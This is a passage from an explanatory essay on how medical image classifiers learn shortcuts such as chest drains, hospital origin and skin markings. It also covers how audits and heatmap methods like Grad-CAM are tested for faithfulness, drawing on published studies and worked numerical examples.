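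A network also identified whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one department's images were archived with black and white reversed. So even a network meant for a single hospital can pick up cues about which department a patient was in.

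A pneumonia network could score better on pooled data by using the hospital as a cue, though the findings above do not show that any network does. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital does not help.

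To test directly whether networks used the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new images from both hospitals and on images from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
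|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the original hospitals, but the gain disappeared in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, because performance changed when the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the other two hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% interval around the network's score of 0.641 there runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the balanced network.

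Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and remove the link between the cue and the diagnosis from the test set. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai to predict fracture and 19 other variables, including the patient's age and sex, the scanner, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The networks did better than chance on all 20. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 but fracture with an AUC of only 0.78.

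The team then matched each test X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was as similar as possible in other ways. Matching should make little difference to a network that recognises broken bones, but it should lower the accuracy of one that relies on the scanner or the patient's age, because those would no longer predict fracture.

| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUC for fracture |
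|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The network scored 0.52 (interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a hip fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched comparison patients, so reliance on shortcuts isn't inevitable. Gale's team had twice as many training images, and a larger share of them showed fractures. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1024 by 1024 pixels, while Badgeley's team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299. A network that can barely detect a fracture line must rely mostly on other cues, and Badgeley's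 network had only 572 fracture images to learn from and reduced each X-ray to ten numbers before classifying it.

The Australian test was somewhat easier to pass because it had fewer recorded variables to match on. The same network had trouble with subtle fractures in the audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, so passing a test for shortcuts doesn't rule out poor performance on hidden subgroups.

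Even an accurate cue can cause errors when a doctor combines the score with other information. If the score is high partly because the patient is old, a doctor who also raises her own estimate because of the patient's age counts age twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. The loss is small, but the doctor cannot correct for it without knowing what went into the score.

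Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, including X-rays, though human experts could not. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can therefore use such signals as shortcuts wherever race correlates with a diagnosis in the training data. They also cite work in which encoding age or sex did not always make a network's predictions unfair. Gichoya's finding is a reason to test diagnostic networks for reliance on race, but it isn't evidence that any particular network relies on it.

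### Adding or removing the cue

The most direct test is to change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone:

1. Choose images in which the cue can be added or removed without altering the signs of disease.
2. Run the finished network on both versions of each image.
3. Compare the scores, and count how many images cross the threshold.
4. Make an edit of the same size somewhere harmless and run the network again, in case any edit at all disturbs it.

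If erasing a chest drain from an image lowers the network's pneumothorax score from 0.91 to 0.35, and erasing a similar strip of shoulder lowers it only to 0.90, the network based that diagnosis partly on the drain.

Surgical ink is a convenient cue to test, because drawing on the skin doesn't change the mole. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how gentian violet, a purple ink, affected a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three image sets of 130 lesions each. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores, and the resulting false positives significantly reduced specificity.

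A network could learn this shortcut if doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises a similar concern, that doctors may have outlined the more suspicious melanomas in its images. If so, the network's score partly reflects the suspicion of the dermatologist who marked the lesion, and she can't treat it as a fully independent second opinion.

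The method works only for a cue that someone already suspects and can edit cleanly. Removing a drain means making up the lung behind it, and a poor edit may introduce a new cue. Generative networks can make subtler changes, and DeGrave's group later used them to audit skin classifiers.

### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. There were few images of the new disease, so researchers often took the positive images from one collection and most or all of the negative ones from another. Joseph Janizek, a researcher at the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, said that this problem, known as worst-case confounding, lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology" (Allen School, 2021). If every positive image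 comes from one source and every negative image from another, a network that recognises the source will have an AUC of 1.0, and randomly splitting the images into training and test sets will not reveal the problem.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Training involves chance, so a fault in one network might not appear in another trained the same way. The team built a network representative of those in dozens of studies, made small variations, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). Performance fell on new datasets, which suggested that the models had learned shortcuts.

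DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a network relies on signs of the disease, because a shortcut may work just as well at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts such as drains, which come from common medical practice.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. They reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

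The simplest search is subgroup testing, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to choose the subgroups. Experts can list them in advance and label the test images accordingly, but this finds only the subgroups they thought of. A radiologist can look for a pattern in the network's mistakes, which is how the drain problem was found, but a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to notice. A computer can also group the images automatically. To test this, the researchers took the numbers that the network's last layers produced for each pneumothorax image, sorted the images into two to five clusters, and compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors but only 17% in the cluster with many errors, a difference that a person comparing the two would probably have noticed.

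The same method did poorly on bone X-rays, where the high-error and low-error clusters had nearly the same share of images with metal hardware, 29% and 26%. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help with the label, so the difference that matters may be missing from the numbers being clustered. Testing by recorded attributes such as age and sex has a different limitation, since hospitals don't record every detail of how they produced an image.

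Researchers can also remove the diseased area from images and test whether a network trained on the background alone still predicts the diagnosis. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with 13 widely used cancer datasets and four standard convolutional networks. They cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels from every image, one from each corner and one from the centre, then trained and tested networks on each set of squares as they had on the whole images. Some networks reached an accuracy as high as 93% on the squares.

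That number may partly reflect real signs of disease, because one of the squares comes from the centre of the image, where a skin lesion usually is, and even a corner of a pathology slide may contain tissue whose colour is related to the disease. Accuracy also has to be compared with the right baseline. In BreakHis, a breast cancer collection among the 13, roughly 69% of the images show cancer, so a network that always answered "cancer" would be right about 69% of the time. BreakHis also has 7,909 images from only 82 patients, and a random split can put the same patient's images in both the training and test sets. A network could then do well by recognising how a patient's tissue had taken the stain. A high score on true background is still a good reason to distrust a dataset. It shows that a shortcut is available, though a network trained on whole images may not have used it.

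A probe is a small classifier attached to an inner layer of a trained network. It predicts the diagnosis from that layer's output alone, so probes on successive layers show how early in the network the diagnosis becomes possible. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its score from 0.5. They planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that noise spread over the whole image showed up in early layers, while a small square in one place showed up in later ones.

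Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for signs of shortcuts in MedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 probes to the encoder and trained them to detect pneumothorax. The probes' confidence stayed low through most of the network and rose from the thirteenth block, which fits a localized cue such as a chest drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains.

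However, I would expect a lung edge to produce the same late rise, since it is also in one place, and confidence also rose for pneumothorax patients without drains. The confidence measure also ignores which side of 0.5 a score is on, so 0.3 and 0.7 count as equally confident. Higher confidence for a healthy patient with a drain could therefore mean that the probe's score moved closer to the right answer.

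The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. But an AUC calculated inside each group can fail to reveal the shortcut. The invented drain detector gives everyone in a group the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups, with no gap. It's more revealing to compare pneumothorax patients who have no drain with healthy patients who do. The drain detector's AUC is then zero, because it scores every healthy patient above every patient with pneumothorax.

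The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had produced the labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five X-rays that Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain". The study gives some reason to suspect that MedCLIP uses drains, but it is much weaker evidence than Zech's experiment with the five training sets.

**Comparing regional rankings.** Achara and colleagues designed a method called OSCAR for cues that people can't see. Take a network that detects pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and suppose the auditor suspects that it uses the patient's sex. OSCAR has six steps:

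1. Train two more networks. One detects effusion but learns from data in which effusion is about equally common in men and women, and the other predicts sex.
2. Make a heatmap for each test image from each of the three networks, showing which parts influenced the output.
3. Divide the image into regions and rank them by importance.
4. Combine the rankings from all the images into one ranking for each network.
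5. Calculate how closely the rankings agree, and test whether the agreement could be due to chance.
6. Map the regions that contribute most to the suspected shortcut.

A small example with invented ranks shows the idea.

| Region | Balanced network | Audited network | Sex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lung base | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Left lung base | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Heart | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breast shadows | 4 | 1 | 1 |
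| Shoulders | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A standard rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a region's two ranks and n is the number of regions. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The balanced network's correlation with the sex network is −0.8 and the audited network's is 0.3, so the audited network has shifted towards the regions that reveal sex. The balanced network is needed for comparison because effusion and sex might both affect the same part of the chest, which would produce some agreement even if the audited network didn't use sex as a cue. OSCAR also uses partial correlations to allow for that overlap.

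On chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly sex was associated with the diagnosis in the training data. Achara and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and it depends on heatmaps, which may not accurately show what the network used. They also found that dimming the suspicious regions improved accuracy for the group on which the network had performed worst. I find that more convincing than the correlations because it tests the effect of changing the input.

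### Reducing the reliance on shortcuts

Once an audit has found a shortcut, developers can try to rebalance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. In the invented drain example, they could show the network the X-rays of the 40 untreated patients four times each, to match the 160 treated ones. To do the same for patients without a pneumothorax, they would have to show the eight X-rays with drains 99 times each, and the network might memorise those eight.

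Another approach is feature disentanglement, which tries to keep information about the cue away from the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. In most of them the network splits its internal features into two blocks, and one block predicts the disease while the other predicts the cue. Training then minimises

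total loss = classification loss + λ × dependence between the blocks

where λ sets how heavily to penalise overlap. They tested the methods on chest X-rays, with effusion as the diagnosis and sex as the cue, and on retinal scans with an artificial cue. Combining rebalancing with disentanglement worked best, and better than rebalancing alone. Some methods separated disease from cue more cleanly than others even when classification results didn't show it. All of this requires knowing the cue and having labels for it.

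To avoid labelling the cue in every image, Boland and colleagues trained a "specialist teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut. They then trained a student network on the large, flawed dataset, with an extra penalty whenever its probes' outputs differed from those of the teacher's probes. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, including on images from other sources. However, many of the shortcuts were artificial, and the method still needs a clean set for the teacher, which is hard to assemble if nobody knows which cues to exclude.

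Many developers now leave a large pretrained encoder unchanged and train only a final classification layer on top of it, so they can't use methods that alter the encoder's features. Pretraining doesn't prevent the classifier from relying on the wrong cues. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that if the encoder's features contain a cue that correlates with the diagnosis, nothing in training stops the final layer from using it.

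Their solution is to adjust the scores. A network learns how common the disease is among patients with drains and among patients without, and builds those rates into its output. In the invented data, 95.2% of patients with drains have a pneumothorax, but only 4.8% of those without. A score r can be converted from a group's own rate, π, to a rate shared by both groups, π*:

adjusted score = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

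With π* set to 50%, the adjustment can reverse the order of two patients. It raises the score of a patient without a drain from 0.30 to 0.89, because 0.30 is very high for a group in which fewer than one in twenty has the disease. It lowers the score of a patient with a drain from 0.90 to 0.31, because 0.90 is low for a group in which nearly everyone has it. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate adjustment for each group on validation images, with weights to even out the disease rates.

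A standard convolutional network, trained on data in which drains and pneumothorax usually went together, had an AUC of 0.995 when both were present or both absent. The AUC was 0.23 when the network had to rank untreated pneumothorax patients above healthy patients with drains. It ranked more than three-quarters of those pairs the wrong way round, which is close to what a pure drain detector would do. After the adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 in both cases.

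So the network had learned to recognise pneumothorax to some extent, but the drain's influence on its final score had hidden this. The adjustment recovered that information without retraining and showed that much of the 0.995 had come from the drain. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times, but the exact figures are still uncertain because the test set had only 100 images. To use the method, a hospital would have to record for every X-ray whether the patient has a drain, or run a second network to detect it. The drain detector that Kina and Petersen used to label their data had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images.

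## Heatmaps and the tests of whether they can be trusted

An audit can show that a network relies on chest drains across thousands of X-rays, but a radiologist has to judge one X-ray at a time. Developers usually give her a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. The way the software computes the colours determines whether a red area over a collapsed lung is good evidence that the network based its diagnosis on the lung.

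### How software makes a heatmap

The simplest heatmap, a gradient map, uses the same calculus as training, but the computer keeps the weights fixed and works out how the score S would change if each pixel x became slightly brighter:

E = ∂S/∂x

Pixels with large gradients get strong colours.

A gradient only describes very small changes, however. Suppose the score rises in step with the brightness of a lung edge until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For an edge with a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the edge blank, even though the score would fall to zero without it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe a remedy called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all zeros, and adds up the gradients on the way from the baseline to the real image:

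E = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. The edge gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. Because of the factor (x − x̄), a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is a black image, no matter how the network used it. This is awkward for X-rays, because the trapped air in a pneumothorax is nearly black.

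Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It takes the weights from CheXNet's final sum and applies them before the feature maps are averaged, separately for each of the 49 cells:

M(i, j) = w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄(i, j)

The 49 values of M average to exactly z − b, so the map divides the network's sum among 49 areas of the X-ray. Each area is large, about 32 by 32 pixels of the shrunken copy, and a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside its area. A cell over the lung may be hot partly because of a nearby tube.

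CAM only works if the network goes straight from averaged feature maps to a score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using gradients to find the weights, and their method has become the most familiar one in medical imaging. It has five steps:

1. Calculate how the score would change with each cell of each feature map in the last convolutional layer.
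2. Average these gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with Z for the number of cells in a map,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)  and  L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here is the calculation for two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −1.

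```
map 1 (× 0.5)    map 2 (× −1)    sum        after ReLU
4   2            0   3            2  -2      2   0
0   2            1   0           -1   1      0   1
```

Suppose map 1 responds to thin bright edges, which raise the pneumothorax score, and map 2 responds to vessel markings that reach the chest wall, which lower it. The top right cell then counts against a pneumothorax as strongly as the top left cell counts for one, but in the finished picture it looks like an area with no evidence. The four sums add up to zero, so in a network like CheXNet these two feature maps would contribute nothing to the score, yet the radiologist would see two warm spots. Software also tends to scale the colours so that the hottest cell is always red, which hides how weak the total is.

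Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because the maps otherwise highlighted more than the object and located it less well. They also reverse the signs of the gradients to make a second map, which shows the regions that lower the score. In the example, this second map would have 0 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. A radiologist who saw both maps would at least know there was evidence both for and against.

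*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes at least eight refinements of Grad-CAM. For example, Layer-CAM gives each cell of a feature map its own weight, and Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and measures the resulting score instead of using gradients. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues also warn that Grad-CAM can be ambiguous when a network predicts several labels from shared feature maps, as CheXNet does with its fourteen findings.

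Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records the change:

influence of a patch = S(whole image) − S(image with the patch covered)

The software then moves to the next patch. This is close to the experiment of erasing a drain, except that the software covers every patch, whatever it contains. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, applied the method to lung CT scans. It is slow, since a scan of 128 by 128 by 128 points, covered in blocks of 4 by 4 by 4, takes 32,768 runs. Occlusion can also miss cues. If a drain and a lung edge are each enough to give a high score, covering either one doesn't change the score, and both stay blank on the map.

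### Marking the lesion and showing what the network used

A heatmap can be judged by its agreement with a radiologist or by its faithfulness to the network, and papers often confuse the two. To measure agreement, researchers ask a radiologist to outline the lesion and check whether the map marks the same place. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what the network used. If an X-ray shows both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the network relied on the drain, a faithful map would mark the drain even though the radiologist would outline the collapsed lung.

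| The network used | The map marks | Agrees with the outline | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge | Lung edge | Yes | Yes |
| Drain | Drain | No | Yes |
| Drain | Lung edge | Yes | No |
| Lung edge | Drain | No | No |

The map in the second row would be useful to a developer looking for shortcuts, even though it would fail a test of agreement. The third row is the most dangerous for a clinician, because the map would pass that test without showing the shortcut.

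A Grad-CAM map shows where the support for a diagnosis lies, but not how much support there is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until a standard network assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the dog's breed a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for the breed still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which it is when the task is finding dogs. In a hospital, the same behaviour would mean that software can draw a convincing map for a disease to which the network assigns almost no probability.

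Agreement is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires an outline to compare the heatmap with. Faithfulness can't be checked this way because nobody knows in advance what the network used, so researchers have looked for tests that a faithful heatmap would have to pass.

### Randomising the network

A heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back to the input, with 17 stages for Inception v3. After each stage they made a new heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original.

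In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. As a medical example, they argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have been explaining the relation between scan and diagnosis.

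Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its maps are unusually crisp, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

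Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But when the signs were ignored, as they are in many displays, the maps still looked much like the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

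The crisp pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use a network. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a network with a single convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout an area of uniform brightness and changes at an edge, so edges appear on the map even if the filter is random. The border of a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray is an edge, so a method that only traced edges would mark it, and a radiologist would probably take the picture for a good explanation.

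However, passing is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. A program that used the weights to choose an arbitrary spot on the image would pass both tests, because the spot would move whenever the weights changed. Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of vision transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the model.

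Failing such a test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to it, so their maps would be similar. The experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

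I still don't think this result justifies using guided backpropagation to explain a chest X-ray, because X-rays contain few clearly separate objects and the drain may lie across the lung.

### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothoraces and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured whether each method located the disease and whether its maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. They also measured how well the maps agreed between two networks with the same design but separate training, and between two networks with different designs.

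All eight methods failed at least one test. Five failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. The researchers measured how well the heatmaps located disease using the area under the precision-recall curve, counting every pixel inside the outline as a positive. A perfect map scores 1.0. The best heatmap scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.404 for a network trained specifically to outline it. The gap was smaller for pneumonia, where the best heatmap scored 0.519 and the specially trained network scored 0.596.

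The specialised networks had an advantage because they learned from outlines, while the classifiers learned only from labels for the whole image. A hospital that wants to know where the pneumothorax is should therefore prefer a network trained to locate it. The comparison is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a classifier that relied on chest drains would score badly on location even if its heatmap were perfectly faithful.

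*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten findings on chest X-rays as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

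Heatmaps score poorly on small findings partly because of the size of their cells. Intersection over union, a common measure of agreement, is the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. If a nodule covers 10 by 10 pixels and the map marks the 32 by 32 cell that contains it, the result is 100/1,024, or about 0.10. The map would get this low score even if the network had used only the nodule.

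Grad-CAM can do far worse on three-dimensional scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a 3D convolutional network with a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice. The convolutional network's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, while the transformer's came from its attention, the internal weights that control how much it draws from each slice and patch. A radiologist with five years' experience assessed 150 heatmaps from each network without being told which network had produced them. He judged whether each map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

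| | Breast MRI | Chest CT | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| AUC, transformer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Right slice, convolutional network | 23 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right slice, transformer | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Lesion core, convolutional network | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Lesion core, transformer | 26 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

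The chest CT column is the most puzzling. The convolutional network distinguished malignant from benign nodules with an AUC of 0.92, yet its maps never pointed to the core of a nodule and identified the right slice in only 14 of 50 cases. The network may have used something other than the nodule, or it may have used the nodule and Grad-CAM displayed it badly. The last layer of a 3D network is coarse in depth as well as in width, so one cell may span many slices. The ratings measure agreement, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

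For the same reason, the transformer's better ratings don't establish that its maps are more faithful. Müller-Franzes and colleagues describe the maps as an improvement in explainability, but they measured only whether the maps marked the lesion. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and came from a single rater. Even so, a difference of 136 to 37 correct slices is too large to blame on one person's judgement, and a radiologist who needs help finding a lesion would be better off with the transformer's maps.

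The outlines are also uncertain. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) used boxes that two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, drew independently around the lesions in 856 breast cancer cases. It grouped the cases by how closely the two sets of boxes matched. Heatmaps from two networks agreed best with the radiologists in the cases where the radiologists agreed best with each other, and the networks also detected more of the cancers in those cases. A low agreement score may therefore be due to a lesion's unclear borders as much as to a poor heatmap.

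### Testing faithfulness more directly

Occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the image is hidden, so researchers can use it as a reference for faster methods. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of heatmap with occlusion maps on 2,510 everyday photographs. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 if two maps ranked every region in the same order, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. By this measure it was, but its correlation with the occlusion maps was still weak.

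Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, but later failed Adebayo's randomisation test. A method can therefore rank first on one test of faithfulness and fail another, which gives a developer who reports only one test some freedom to choose the more favourable result.

A related test removes the regions that the heatmap ranks highest and measures how fast the score falls. Suppose an X-ray has a pneumothorax score of 0.90. If covering the hottest 5% of the image lowers the score to 0.40, while covering a random 5% lowers it only to 0.85, the heatmap has identified something that affects the network's score. But as with occlusion, an X-ray with black patches is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may be a reaction to the patches themselves. Comparison with random patches removes only some of that effect.

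Researchers often don't know what a network bases its diagnoses on, so they can test heatmap methods on a network built to have a known basis. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with images that contain a digit and a shape, where a network trained to name the digit doesn't need the shape. In medical imaging, a developer could add a small artificial mark to the X-rays of patients with a disease, train a network that depends on the mark, confirm the dependence by removing the mark, and then check whether the heatmap highlights it. A method that misses the mark can't be relied on to reveal a real chest drain. A method that finds it could still miss other features, because a bright artificial square is easier to display than a diffuse change in texture.

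Many medical studies don't report testing their explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 that used explanations with scans, mammograms or ultrasound images of cancer. Only 193 reported any check of the explanations.

| Main kind of check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Opinion of experts or users | 104 |
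| A mixture of methods | 74 |
| Quantitative measures | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical knowledge | 8 |
| None reported | 178 |

The categories overlap slightly, because experts mostly judged whether an explanation fitted their own reasoning, which is a form of agreement. Most of the quantitative measures were figures such as AUC, which assess the network's predictions, not the explanation. Some of the 74 mixed studies may have done better, but the usual standard in this field is that a doctor finds the picture plausible. Adebayo's experiments showed that a picture can look plausible even when the network that produced it is random.

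### The dispute over single cases

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that present methods cannot justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. Part of their argument would apply even to a faithful heatmap, which can show that an area mattered but not what the network found there. A hot area over the lung might contain an opacity typical of pneumonia, the border of the heart and a texture produced by the X-ray machine, and any of them could have raised the score. The clinician has to infer the reason herself, and she is likely to assume that the network used the sign she would have used and to take the map as confirmation of what she already believed.

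They also point out that an explanation comes from a second piece of software with errors of its own, so if a map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the network or in the map. They conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of the network's performance, including external validation, and should not demand explanations as a substitute.

Gandomkar and colleagues' study gives some support to the point about location. They showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps of 20 lung CT cases and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only 5 of 41 areas. The criterion for agreement must have been strict, because average agreement ranged from 50% to 72% across the groups of cases. The results for the three benign cases the network had called malignant are more telling. Most radiologists described the marked areas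 as nodules and used terms associated with cancer, such as "spiculated", more often than for the benign cases the network had classified correctly. Seeing where the network had found its evidence did not give them grounds to reject its mistake. However, three cases are too few to show how often this would happen.

A heatmap can also be right most of the time and still provide little reassurance. Suppose a network bases 80% of its correct pneumothorax diagnoses on the lung and 20% on a drain that lies across the lung. A coarse map marks the lung in 90% of the first group and, because the drain is close, in 60% of the second. Out of 100 correct diagnoses, the map marks the lung in 72 + 12 = 84, and the network used the lung in 72 of those. A radiologist who sees the lung marked should therefore raise her confidence that the network used it only from 80% to 86%, but she may well raise it much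 further.

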